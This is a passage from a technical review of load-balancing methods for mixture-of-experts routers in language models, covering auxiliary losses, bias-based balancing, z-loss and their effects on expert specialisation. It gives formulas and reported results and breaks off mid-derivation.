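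They also varied the number of classes in each batch while keeping every image equally likely to appear over the course of training. With two classes per batch instead of 960, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell by 17.7 percentage points for two of the methods, but by less than one point for two methods without such a term. With the narrow batches, the groups that one network learned tended to reflect shape, pose or texture instead of the kind of object.

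A language model is less likely to discard a useful concept entirely, because it is also trained to predict the next token. An expert layer can represent a concept without dedicating an expert to it, and an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input. The more plausible risk is that the units stop corresponding to the concept while the model still represents it.

Assuming equal sizes is not always harmful. *Information-Maximization Clustering based on Squared-Loss Mutual Information* (2011) tested a clustering method on four artificial datasets with classes of unequal size. In some of them, one class was four times as large as the other. Giving the method the true class sizes instead of equal ones made a negligible difference.

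A target has to resemble the frequencies in the data to help, and an unequal target that doesn't resemble them can also do harm. Assran and colleagues trained on plant and animal photographs with very unequal classes, and improved performance on all six test tasks by replacing the equal target with the true class frequencies. A generic power-law target helped on five of the six, mostly by less. But when they used the power-law target on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, accuracy on a separate image-classification task fell from 81.7% to 63.8%. For the concepts in a language model, nobody knows the frequencies in advance.

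## How routers are made to balance

Most developers of mixture-of-experts models aim to use all experts equally, but their methods change different parts of the layer. The auxiliary load-balancing loss changes the router's weights through the gradient. Bias-based balancing changes only the comparison that decides which experts run. Expert choice and balanced assignment drop the rule that each token goes to its $k$ best-scoring experts.

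### The auxiliary loss

For a layer with $N$ experts, Qiu and colleagues write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

and training adds it to the task loss with a weight $\alpha$. Here $f_i$ is the share of all selections that go to expert $i$, so the shares sum to one even when each token uses several experts. $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$, from a softmax over all $N$ scores.

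Suppose four experts have shares $f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and average probabilities $P = (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15)$. The loss is

$$4\,(0.7\times 0.55 + 3\times 0.1\times 0.15) = 4\times 0.43 = 1.72.$$

If every share and every probability were 0.25, it would be 1.

The loss treats each share $f_i$ as a fixed number and sends the gradient through $P_i$, because the probabilities change smoothly with the scores. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* that the shares come from a top-$k$ selection, and that a tiny change in the scores almost never changes which experts are in the top $k$. The gradient of the shares is therefore zero almost everywhere, so directly penalising their distance from $1/N$ would be simpler but would not train the router.

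To see what this gradient does, let $z_k(t)$ be the router's raw score, or logit, for expert $k$ on token $t$, and let $p_k(t)$ be the resulting probability. In a batch of $T$ tokens, raising $p_i(t)$ raises the weighted loss at the rate $\alpha N f_i/T$. Raising the logit $z_k(t)$ increases $p_k(t)$ and takes probability away from all the other experts. Hou and Yurtsever combine the two effects, which in this notation gives

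$$\frac{\partial(\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}})}{\partial z_k(t)} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\;p_k(t)\Big(f_k-\sum_i p_i(t)\,f_i\Big).$$

The sum is the experts' average share, weighted by their probabilities on this token. Gradient descent lowers the logit of any expert whose share is above this average and raises the others. In the example, a token with probabilities $(0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15)$ gives an average share of 0.43. In units of $\alpha/T$, the gradient is $4\times0.55\times0.27 = 0.594$ for the busy expert and $4\times0.15\times(-0.33) = -0.198$ for each of the others.

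Because of the factor $p_k(t)$, the push is weakest for the experts that need it most. An expert with a probability of 0.001 on a token gets less than a hundredth of the push it would get at 0.15. The formula also applies to every token, including those the router didn't send to expert $k$. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) points out that every token therefore contributes to each expert's router vector. In models with 64 routed experts, the router vectors became strongly aligned, which makes the experts' scores more similar.

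The value of the loss is a poor measure of balance. Suppose a router with two experts sends 60% of tokens to A with a probability of 0.51 and 40% to B with a probability of 0.99. The average probabilities are then 0.31 and 0.69, and the loss is 0.92, lower than at perfect balance. Researchers therefore usually report MaxVio, which depends only on the loads. If $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $\bar n = kT/N$ is an equal share,

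$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i n_i-\bar n}{\bar n}.$$

MaxVio is 0 at perfect balance and $N/k-1$ when one expert receives every token. It is 1.8 in the four-expert example with one expert per token.

### A bias that affects only selection

Lean Wang and colleagues proposed a method without this loss in 2024, and DeepSeek adopted it for its V3 model. The layer adds an offset $b_i$ to each expert's score before it picks the top $k$, and changes the offset after every training step:

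$$S(x) = \text{TopK}_i\big(s_i(x)+b_i\big), \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i+u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n-n_i).$$

An expert with too many tokens loses $u$, and one with too few gains $u$. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 measures the load over the whole batch at each step.

Consider one token in a layer that selects two of four experts:

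| Expert | Router's score | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 |

With the bias, the layer runs A and C instead of A and B. The bias affects only which experts run. The output weights still come from the router's own scores, so A gets $0.80/1.30 = 0.62$ and C gets 0.38. If the weights came from the sums of score and bias, C would get 0.46.

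*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that the bias starts at zero and receives no gradient. Without a balancing loss, the router learns only through the output weights of the selected experts. The bias balances the load gradually. With the common step size of $u = 0.001$, an underloaded expert gains 0.002 per step on an overloaded one, so C needs 50 steps to make up B's original lead of 0.10. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a small auxiliary loss within each sequence.

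Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that under simplifying assumptions each expert's load comes within $N-1$ tokens of an equal share and stays there. In Hou and Yurtsever's 64-expert models, where an equal share is 4,096 tokens, that would be a deviation of at most 1.5%. Real loads vary more because every step brings different text. Hou and Yurtsever measured typical step-to-step fluctuations of about 300 tokens, five times what independent random choices would produce.

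### Expert choice and balanced assignment

Both of these methods change how the layer matches tokens with experts. Suppose two tokens have the following scores and each of two experts should process one token:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary routing sends both tokens to A.

In *expert choice*, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, those that score highest for it. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) notes that this guarantees equal loads in every batch with no further mechanism. But tokens no longer get equal computation. In the example, token 1 has the higher score for both experts, so both take it and token 2 gets none. The method also leaks information about later tokens, because their scores affect whether an expert takes an earlier token in the same text. A model that generates text one token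 at a time doesn't have those later tokens.

*Balanced assignment* fixes both sides, so that every token gets exactly $k$ experts and every expert gets exactly $kT/N$ tokens. Among all such arrangements, it looks for the one with the highest total score:

$$\max_{M}\;\sum_{t,i} M_{t,i}\,s_i(t) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i M_{t,i}=k,\quad \sum_t M_{t,i}=\frac{kT}{N}.$$

Here $M_{t,i}$ is 1 if token $t$ goes to expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, sending token 1 to B and token 2 to A gives a total of 1.5, compared with 1.0 the other way round. The method therefore moves the token that loses least. BASE Layers (2021) trains models this way. The drawback is that the layer has to solve a joint problem over the whole batch. Li says that both this method and expert choice failed to replace ordinary top-$k$ routing because they fit poorly with token-by-token generation.

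Bias-based balancing indirectly solves the same problem. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that every batch has biases that reproduce the best balanced assignment, apart from ties. In the example, any bias between 0.1 and 0.6 on expert B works, because it moves token 1 but not token 2. Because a bias is one number per expert, the model can keep using it when it generates text.

*Quantile Balancing*, which the language model Kimi K3 uses, calculates each expert's bias directly instead of adjusting it in small steps. It finds the bias that would have put the expert in the top $k$ on a fraction $k/N$ of the last batch's tokens, if the cutoff on each token had stayed the same, and uses that bias on the next batch.

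### Why the loss leaves an error

Hou and Yurtsever treat balancing as a feedback control problem, in which a controller measures an error and corrects it. Suppose a heater's power is proportional to how far a room is below its target temperature. The room will settle somewhat below the target, because at the target the heater would be off while heat still leaked out. A controller that adds up past errors can keep the heater on even when the current error is zero.

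For an expert, the error is

$$e_i = \frac{\bar n-n_i}{\bar n},$$

which is positive if the expert has too few tokens and 1 if it has none. The auxiliary loss pushes in proportion to the current error. If the task loss keeps pulling tokens towards an expert with a strength $g$, the two forces cancel when $\alpha c\,e = -g$ for some constant $c$. The remaining imbalance has the size $g/(\alpha c)$, so a stronger loss makes it smaller but cannot remove it. By contrast, a bias that follows

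$$b_i \leftarrow b_i+K e_i$$

keeps changing as long as there is a lasting error. Once the error is gone, the bias keeps its value and goes on offsetting the pull.

The auxiliary loss does not fit this description exactly, because its updates also accumulate in the router's weights. Hou and Yurtsever recognise this and base their interpretation on where the system settles. The sign-based bias also accumulates past errors, but only their direction, not their size. It therefore stops drifting when an expert has too many tokens as often as it has too few, even if the overloads are much larger than the shortfalls.

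Hou and Yurtsever tested the methods in the books-to-code runs. The table gives MaxVio over the final 2,000 steps, long after the data switched to code. The figures for the three balancing methods are averages over six random seeds.

| Method | 16 experts | 32 experts | 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 4.44 | 5.13 | 6.08 |
| Auxiliary loss, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| Sign-based bias | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
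| Linear bias | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With 64 experts, an equal share is 12.5% of tokens. The busiest expert processed about 28% of tokens with the loss, 22.5% with the sign-based bias and 17.5% with the linear bias.

This comparison changes both where the method acts and how it uses past errors. A separate test isolates the second difference by setting the bias in proportion to the current error alone. At its best strength, the proportional bias lowered MaxVio only to 2.86, compared with 0.40 for the accumulating bias. Weaker settings could not restore experts that were receiving too few tokens, and stronger ones overshot because a bias calculated after one step only takes effect on the next.

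The auxiliary loss can match the bias in balance if $\alpha$ is large enough, but it raises perplexity more. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training the released OLMoE model on code, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 4 reduced MaxVio from 4.43 to 0.23 but increased perplexity on code from 2.19 to 2.29. The linear bias reached a MaxVio of 0.90 with perplexity still at 2.19, while a loss with $\alpha = 0.4$ gave about the same balance (0.95) and a perplexity of 2.25. Both methods raised perplexity on text like that of OLMoE's earlier training, from 7.21 with the weakest loss to 7.39 with the bias and 7.60 with $\alpha = 0.4$.

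These numbers fit the control interpretation only loosely. Making the balancing loss 400 times as strong reduced MaxVio by a factor of 19, while the simple formula predicts a factor of 400. MaxVio also includes fluctuations between batches, which a stronger loss cannot remove, and the pull of the task loss may not stay constant.

A bias can also be too strong. At the largest settings of both bias methods, MaxVio was close to its maximum of 7, so on a typical step nearly every token went to the same expert. Yet no expert was underused over 2,000 steps, because the overload kept moving from one expert to another. The best strength for the linear bias fell about threefold each time the number of experts doubled.

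### When there are hundreds of experts

A result from Li, Rothermel and colleagues seems to contradict this one. In a study of more than 2,000 training runs with up to 1,024 experts per layer, they compared auxiliary losses of two strengths, each with and without a sign-based bias. With the bias, loads became drastically more uneven as the number of experts grew, and above 128 experts the bias also harmed performance.

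The two studies partly agree, since the sign-based bias also did worse with more experts in Hou and Yurtsever's runs. The measure may exaggerate the trend, because Li, Rothermel and colleagues divide the largest load by the average, and this ratio can be at most $N/k$. With four experts per token, that limit rises from 16 for 64 experts to 256 for 1,024. But the same limit applies to the runs without the bias, so it can't explain why the bias made such a difference.

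Hou and Yurtsever suggest that the step of 0.001, which they took from DeepSeek-V3, is too coarse for so many experts. A calculation supports this if their routers use softmax scores, as OLMoE's does. Softmax scores sum to one, so the average score is about 0.016 with 64 experts and 0.001 with 1,024. A single step therefore changes an expert's score by about 6% of the average with 64 experts and about 100% with 1,024. DeepSeek-V3 computes each expert's score separately with a sigmoid, so its scores don't have to shrink as experts are added. Hou and Yurtsever also report that Lean Wang and colleagues used a linear update instead of the sign-based one for softmax routers.

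The step size seems to matter little at 64 experts, since Hou and Yurtsever got indistinguishable results with 0.001 and 0.0001. Li, Rothermel and colleagues tried only one value, so the explanation remains untested at the sizes where it would matter most.

The length of training may also play a part. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, trained models that select 3 of 768 experts and found that the sign-based bias does badly at first and well later:

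| MaxVio | Auxiliary loss | Sign-based bias |
|---|---|---|
| Worst layer and step | 70.8 | 211.2 |
| Average over training | 1.72 | 1.94 |
| Average over the last 1,000 steps | 1.48 | 0.73 |

A fixed-size bias update is too small to correct a huge early overload quickly. These runs lasted about 30,000 training steps, but the smallest models in the main comparisons of *Slicing and Dicing* trained for only about 1,000, based on about 20 tokens per active parameter and roughly a million tokens per step. Some of those shorter runs may have ended before the bias had settled.

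Jin, Qiu and colleagues propose adjusting the bias in proportion to the error, with an extra correction when an expert's imbalance is getting worse. Their method more than halved the worst MaxVio compared with the best of the other methods. Hou and Yurtsever had found that reacting to changes in the error makes balance worse, but their version reacted to every change, including when the imbalance was already shrinking.

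It is also unclear which method produces the better model. With the bias, DeepSeek-V3 reportedly performed better than models that rely on an auxiliary loss alone. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, a 10.3-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3% on seven tasks with the bias and 66.3% with the loss. The researchers tuned the bias separately at that scale and used a step of 0.01, ten times the usual value.

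### Balance within a small batch

Even ideal biases can only balance the load across a batch as a whole. During training, processors work through a large batch in small pieces, called microbatches, using the same biases for each. If one microbatch is mostly code and another mostly prose, each may overload different experts even though the total load is even. The processors then have to wait for the busiest expert in each microbatch.

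Neitemeier and colleagues measured this gap in models that select 6 of 256 experts. With an exact version of Quantile Balancing, MaxVio in the worst layer was 0.74 over the full batch but 5.38 within microbatches. They added a correction to the gradient of each expert's score, proportional to how overloaded the expert was in the current microbatch. Unlike the gradient from the auxiliary loss, this correction does not depend on how overloaded the other experts are. It lowered the two figures to 0.60 and 3.49.

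In a longer run, a version of the correction reduced MaxVio within microbatches from 5.14 to 4.15 but raised it over the full batch from 0.44 to 0.63. Average accuracy hardly changed. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Balancing within small batches also pushes the router more strongly to spread each kind of text across experts.

### Even counts, uneven weights

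MaxVio is calculated from the number of tokens each expert receives, but an expert's effect also depends on its output weight. In a 2026 study of large models with 512 experts per layer, Li, Jin and colleagues therefore propose MaxVio$_{\text{mass}}$, which replaces each expert's token count in the formula with its total output weight.

In the earlier example of four equally loaded experts, the average weight was 0.45 for two of them and 0.05 for the other two. The ordinary MaxVio is 0, while the weight-based version is $(0.45-0.25)/0.25 = 0.8$.

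Neither of the main balancing methods corrects this. The auxiliary loss has no further effect once the loads are equal. The bias responds only to selection counts, and it can even cause the problem. For example, if it promotes an expert with a score of 0.02 to run alongside one with a score of 0.80, the promoted expert counts as a full selection but receives only 2.4% of the output weight. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in some layers of Kimi K3 the bias overrides the router's first choice on more than 70% of tokens, and that it occasionally promotes experts that the router ranked below 400th.

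Li, Jin and colleagues trace one such failure to the router z-loss, which many developers add alongside a balancing method:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\Big(\log\sum_{i} e^{z_i(t)}\Big)^2.$$

Its purpose is to keep the logits from growing so large that they cause numerical errors. Some developers also treat it as a balancing tool, but nothing in the formula favours equal use. With four experts, logits of $(0, -20, -20, -20)$ on every token give a z-loss of almost exactly zero, although the first expert has nearly all the probability. The gradient with respect to $z_k(t)$ is

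$$\frac{2}{T}\,p_k(t)\,\log\sum_i e^{z_i(t)}.$$

Gradient descent changes the favourite expert's logit the most. It lowers that logit if the logarithm is positive, which evens out the probabilities, and raises it if the logarithm is negative, which makes them less even.

Li, Jin and colleagues report that in models with about 50 billion parameters, a large z-loss coefficient causes the experts in the last layer to collapse, so that a few experts take most of the output weight. The count-based MaxVio does not detect this. The same z-loss happened to help the first layers, where the router had only weak preferences among experts.

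Whether a coefficient is large depends on the software. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that code can multiply or divide the same coefficient by $k$, the number of selected experts, depending on how it adds up the loss over them. If a layer selects eight experts, the gradient can therefore be 64 times stronger in one implementation than in another.

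A z-loss with a small coefficient may well be harmless. Li, Rothermel and colleagues removed the z-loss in early tests on small models and saw little effect on performance. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.0001 and argues that the z-loss does not interfere with the bias, because selection depends on sigmoid scores plus the bias instead of on the logits directly. That argument is too strong, since the sigmoid scores are computed from the same logits. If all 512 experts had equal logits, the z-loss would be lowest when each sigmoid score was about 0.002. A bias step of 0.001 would then be about half the size of each score. A small coefficient may never push the scores that low, but then the z-loss would be harmless because of the coefficient's size, not because selection uses sigmoid scores.

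Even when routing weights are balanced, experts may contribute almost nothing, because their outputs can be close to zero. Jin, Li and colleagues saw this in models that select 8 of 768 experts and use a sign-based bias. In the lower layers, the experts' own parameters shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size. Load and training loss eventually looked normal, and all of these experts were still receiving tokens, yet switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

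They attribute the shrinkage partly to AdamW, a common version of the Adam training algorithm. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. The gradients in these layers were so small that the constant made up most of the divisor, which made the updates too small to offset weight decay, the steady shrinking of all weights during training. Reducing the constant to $10^{-12}$ kept the experts' weights from becoming too small, but performance on other tasks did not improve correspondingly.

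A temporary change early in training worked better. For the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps, Jin, Li and colleagues also trained an early expert layer to predict the next token directly, so that it could not rely on later layers to make the prediction. In a model with 180 billion parameters, this prevented the collapse, made the loads more even and raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.8 points.

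## What balancing does to expert specialisation

Equal loads and equal output weights do not guarantee that experts do different work. The usual balancing methods contain no information about which experts suit which kinds of input, so any such match has to come from the task loss. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) calls a balancing loss *aggregate* if it depends only on the router's scores and on overall counts. The standard auxiliary loss and the original losses of Shazeer and colleagues are all aggregate. An aggregate loss can make the router send tokens to neglected experts, but it doesn't steer each token to the expert that suits it best, because it doesn't depend on what the experts output or on how well the model would have predicted the next token with different experts.

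Hu and colleagues note that balancing constrains how much the model uses each expert but not what the expert learns. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an expert learns from the tokens it receives. How much specialisation survives depends mostly on the stretch of data over which the loads must be equal.

### A few sequences or the whole batch

Common training software computes the auxiliary loss separately in each of a batch's $M$ microbatches, which often hold only a handful of sequences, and averages the results:

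$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{(j)} P_i^{(j)}.$$

Qiu and colleagues instead add up the expert counts across processors. This gives each expert's share $\bar f_i$ of the whole, or *global*, batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\,\bar P_i.$$

Suppose one microbatch is all code and another all prose, and the router sends code to expert A and prose to expert B with certainty. Within each microbatch one expert gets every token, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{micro}}$ is 2, the highest value it can take with two experts. Over both microbatches each expert gets half the tokens, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is 1, its value at perfect balance. Microbatches like these are common because developers usually fill each one with text from a single domain.

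Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4 billion parameters that select 4 of 64 experts, and varied only the number of sequences over which they balanced the load. The table gives the models' average perplexity on test texts from several domains.

| Sequences per balancing group | Auxiliary loss | Sign-based bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 32 | 8.062 | not tested |
| 512 | 8.038 | 8.080 |

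Global balance also lowered perplexity in larger models, from 5.778 to 5.603 with 15 billion parameters and from 5.862 to 5.779 with 43 billion.

The bias benefited even more than the loss. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that bias-based balancing gives experts the most freedom to specialise because it adds nothing to the gradient. The table indicates that this freedom is of little use if the bias responds to the load in only a few sequences.

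Balancing over a global batch could help because the batch contains more varied text than a microbatch, or because it contains more tokens and so gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's load. To test which mattered, Qiu and colleagues computed the loads from a random sample of the global batch with only as many tokens as a microbatch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch. In a longer run with microbatches of two sequences, perplexity was 7.383 with microbatch balance, 7.198 with global balance and 7.214 with the random sample. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the variety of the tokens rather than their number.

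Weakening the microbatch loss is no substitute for global balance. Halving its weight lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, a tenth of the improvement from global balance, and reducing the weight to an eighth gave 8.159. The problem is the requirement to balance load within each microbatch, more than the weight given to it.

### Domains concentrate on fewer experts

Qiu and colleagues also recorded how often each expert was active on different kinds of text. With microbatch balance, most experts were active equally often on English literature, and none had a frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balance, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. An equal share would be about 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.025 in the larger ones.

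General Chinese text, Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their most active experts, few of which were among the most active for code. General English text had fewer strongly favoured experts. Under global balance, the router also assigned a larger share of its probability to the experts it selected.

These frequencies show that the experts are more specialised by domain, but not what any expert computes, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the specialisation more rigorously. The frequencies also don't separate the benefit of specialised experts from the benefit of letting the router follow the task loss more closely.

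Specialisation is easier to lose late in training than to gain. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with microbatch balance throughout and 7.199 with global balance throughout. Switching from microbatch to global balance after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, which lost almost half of the benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing choices settling early. But switching from global to microbatch balance after 50,000 steps gave 7.373, which lost nearly all of the benefit. An early preference for particular experts evidently does not last if the router must later spread every domain evenly.

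Global balance slows each step because individual processors can still have uneven loads. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding a microbatch loss with 1% of the weight of the global loss reduced this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. Engineers can therefore recover much of the lost speed without requiring strictly equal loads in every microbatch.

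### How much the choice of expert reveals

Hou and Yurtsever summarise specialisation in a single number, the mutual information between a token's domain and the experts it uses. For $D$ equally common domains, it is

$$I = H(e)-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}H(e\mid d).$$

The entropy $H(e)$ measures how unpredictable the selected expert is across all the text, and $H(e\mid d)$ measures how unpredictable it is within domain $d$. If knowing the domain doesn't help predict the expert, the two entropies are equal and $I$ is zero. If the selected expert always identifies the domain, $I$ reaches its maximum of $\ln D$.

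$I$ is less intuitive than a percentage of tokens. With two domains and two experts, if expert A takes 65% of code and expert B takes 65% of prose, $I$ is only about 7% of its maximum, even though the preference is clear. If both shares were 90%, $I$ would be about 53% of its maximum.

Hou and Yurtsever used 256 passages of 4,096 tokens from each of seven domains. The released OLMoE model scored 0.141, also about 7% of the maximum of 1.95. The score fell to 0.0007 when they shuffled the domain labels, so the preference is weak but real.

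They then continued training OLMoE, either on a mixture of six domains or directly on code. The next table gives each run's final mutual information, always measured over all seven domains, and MaxVio on the kind of text used for training. These MaxVio values come from about a million tokens per domain, so they are not comparable with the earlier single-step figures.

| Method | Mixed text: MaxVio | Mixed text: $I$ | Code only: MaxVio | Code only: $I$ |
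|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 |
| Auxiliary loss, $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 |
| Sign-based bias | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| Sign-based bias, then removed | 0.87 | 0.147 | 4.14 | 0.110 |
| Linear bias | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.074 |
| Linear bias, then removed | 0.88 | 0.147 | 4.14 | 0.111 |

On mixed text, the linear bias made the loads almost perfectly even with almost no loss of mutual information. However, OLMoE was originally trained with an auxiliary loss, so balancing had already shaped its router before the comparison began. The comparison therefore does not measure how specialised a model would become if it were trained without balancing.

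The bias nearly halved the mutual information when it balanced a stream of code alone. Balancing that stream spreads code over all the experts, and each expert's bias applies to every token, whatever its domain. About half of the reduction came from code itself and the rest from the other six domains, which the same biases pushed towards more similar experts.

Hou and Yurtsever recovered more than half of the lost specialisation by setting the biases to zero and running the same model again. The router's scores had therefore kept much of their preference for particular domains, even though the biases had overridden it. The recovery was greater when the model first trained on mixed text with the bias in place. $I$ was then 0.077 with the bias and 0.125 without it, compared with 0.143 for the run that never used balancing.

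The auxiliary loss can't be switched off in the same way, because it changes the router's weights. At its default strength, it kept more information on code than the bias did, but it barely balanced the load, leaving the busiest expert with more than five times an equal share. When Hou and Yurtsever raised $\alpha$ to 0.4, the loss kept less information than the bias and still balanced the load less well. A fair comparison requires similar levels of balance, and at those levels the bias does better.

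These figures come from one model and one training run per setting. Hou and Yurtsever estimated uncertainty by resampling the test passages, which does not account for randomness in training. The seven domains are also too broad to reveal narrower specialities such as closing brackets. The measure counts each selected expert separately, so it would miss domains that can be identified only from combinations of experts.

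### Overwritten or only misrouted

Interpreting routing in a model with biases requires looking at both the biased scores, which determine which experts run, and the unbiased scores, which indicate which experts the router would have selected without the biases. A label based on the unbiased scores may describe those scores well but still be wrong about what the model does.

The distinction also helps explain why the models trained on code with a balancing bias had a higher perplexity on earlier kinds of text (7.36 and 7.39) than the model trained without balancing (7.23). Hou and Yurtsever suggest that the bias forces code onto experts that had specialised in other domains, which could overwrite what those experts had learned.

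Their own test suggests instead that, in these runs, the experts kept their knowledge while the biases sent tokens to other experts. Removing the biases lowered perplexity on the earlier text to 7.17 and 7.20, slightly better than without balancing. If code had overwritten the experts, changing the routing would not have restored their performance. Perplexity on code also improved, from 2.19 to 2.17.

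Some overwriting may still have occurred in the runs that began with mixed text, where removing the bias lowered perplexity on earlier text from 6.28 to about 6.13, but the unbalanced model reached 6.07. The gap between biased and unbalanced models was also much larger in longer runs. When models trained directly on code for two or five times as long, it was about 0.65. Hou and Yurtsever do not report removing the biases from those models, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from misrouting.

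Removing the biases also brings back most of the imbalance, and Hou and Yurtsever do not recommend running the model without them.

### Experts that learn the same things

Mutual information describes which experts receive a token. Two experts could receive different tokens and still compute nearly the same function, or receive the same tokens and compute different ones. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that the auxiliary loss makes experts similar through a feedback loop:

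1. The loss spreads similar tokens over many experts.
2. These experts receive similar gradients, so their outputs become more alike.
3. The task loss then gives the router less reason to prefer one expert over another.
4. The balancing loss has more influence over the router, which spreads tokens more evenly still.

The third step follows from the router gradient that Hua and colleagues derived, which is zero if all experts produce the same output.

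To break the loop, Guo and colleagues keep the auxiliary loss and add two others. An orthogonality loss penalises the projection of one selected expert's output onto another's for the same token. A variance loss rewards routing weights that differ from token to token:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i(t)-\bar g_i\big)^2.$$

$g_i(t)$ is the weight of expert $i$ on token $t$, or zero if the router does not select it, and $\bar g_i$ is its average over the batch. An expert with a weight of 0.5 on every token has zero variance. If it has a weight of 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.25. The loss therefore favours decisive routing without requiring experts to be used unevenly.

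Guo and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning three released models. The added losses reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 44.8% with the auxiliary loss alone to 50.9%, and most other tasks improved too. MaxVio stayed at about 2.5 with the added losses, compared with 6.1 when they trained without the auxiliary loss, so the experts overlapped less without sacrificing balance.

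Neither added loss requires the experts to be meaningful, though. The orthogonality loss makes experts that run on the same token write in different directions, but it doesn't determine which kinds of token each expert receives. The variance loss would reward a router even if it confidently sent each token to an arbitrary expert. Completely arbitrary routing is unlikely, because accuracy improved, but that improvement doesn't show whether a person could describe the experts.

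### Less redundancy without narrower routing

Omi and colleagues trace redundancy between experts to early in training, when token vectors change quickly. When a router's probabilities are nearly uniform, a small change in a token's vector can send the token to different experts.

They replace the auxiliary loss with one that doesn't involve loads. If the columns of $R$ are the experts' router vectors, the loss is

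$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \|R^{\top}R-I\|_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between $R^{\top}R$ and the identity matrix. It is zero when all the router vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Such a router cannot increase the distance between two tokens, so similar tokens receive similar scores. But it does not preserve all differences. In the larger model, the router reads only 32 dimensions of a 1,536-dimensional vector, so two very different tokens can also receive the same scores.

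To measure redundancy, Omi and colleagues passed the same tokens through every expert and averaged the cosine similarity between each pair's outputs. In the larger model, similarity in the least redundant layer was 0.0241 with the auxiliary loss and 0.0028 with the new loss. Perplexity fell from 8.517 to 8.304. The relative reduction in similarity is large, but even at 0.0241 the outputs were almost perpendicular on average. The measure also includes experts' outputs on tokens that the router would never send them.

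The new loss kept every expert in use, while training without any balancing left some unused, so the loss is a way to enforce a minimum load. Omi and colleagues do not report how even the loads were, and the formula does not guarantee equal loads. If the average token vector points towards one expert's router vector, that expert can score highly on most tokens even when all the router vectors are perpendicular.

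A comparison with bias-based balancing suggests that much of the improvement comes from leaving out the auxiliary loss. The smaller model selects 4 of 32 experts, and all of these versions use softmax scores:

| Balancing method | Perplexity | Average share of experts used in a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 14.086 | 100% |
| Orthogonality loss on the router | 13.685 | 100% |
| Sign-based bias | 13.708 | 50.5% |
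| Bias and auxiliary loss | 14.154 | 99.7% |
| Bias and orthogonality loss | 13.695 | 75.5% |

The orthogonality loss and the bias gave almost the same perplexity, although one router used every expert in each sequence and the other used only about half. Redundancy can therefore be reduced without concentrating each text on fewer experts, and such concentration does not necessarily improve perplexity. The auxiliary-loss baseline may also have done worse because it balanced load over less than the global batch. Omi and colleagues do not include a global-batch version for comparison.

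### Why a router stops using what tokens share

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a geometric explanation of how balancing changes the router. Suppose each token's vector is a shared part $\mu$ plus a part of its own:

$$x_t = \mu+\xi_t,$$

where the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. For a router matrix $W$ with one row per expert, they study a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and equal shares:

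$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}=\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \operatorname{softmax}(Wx_t)-\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\|^2.$$

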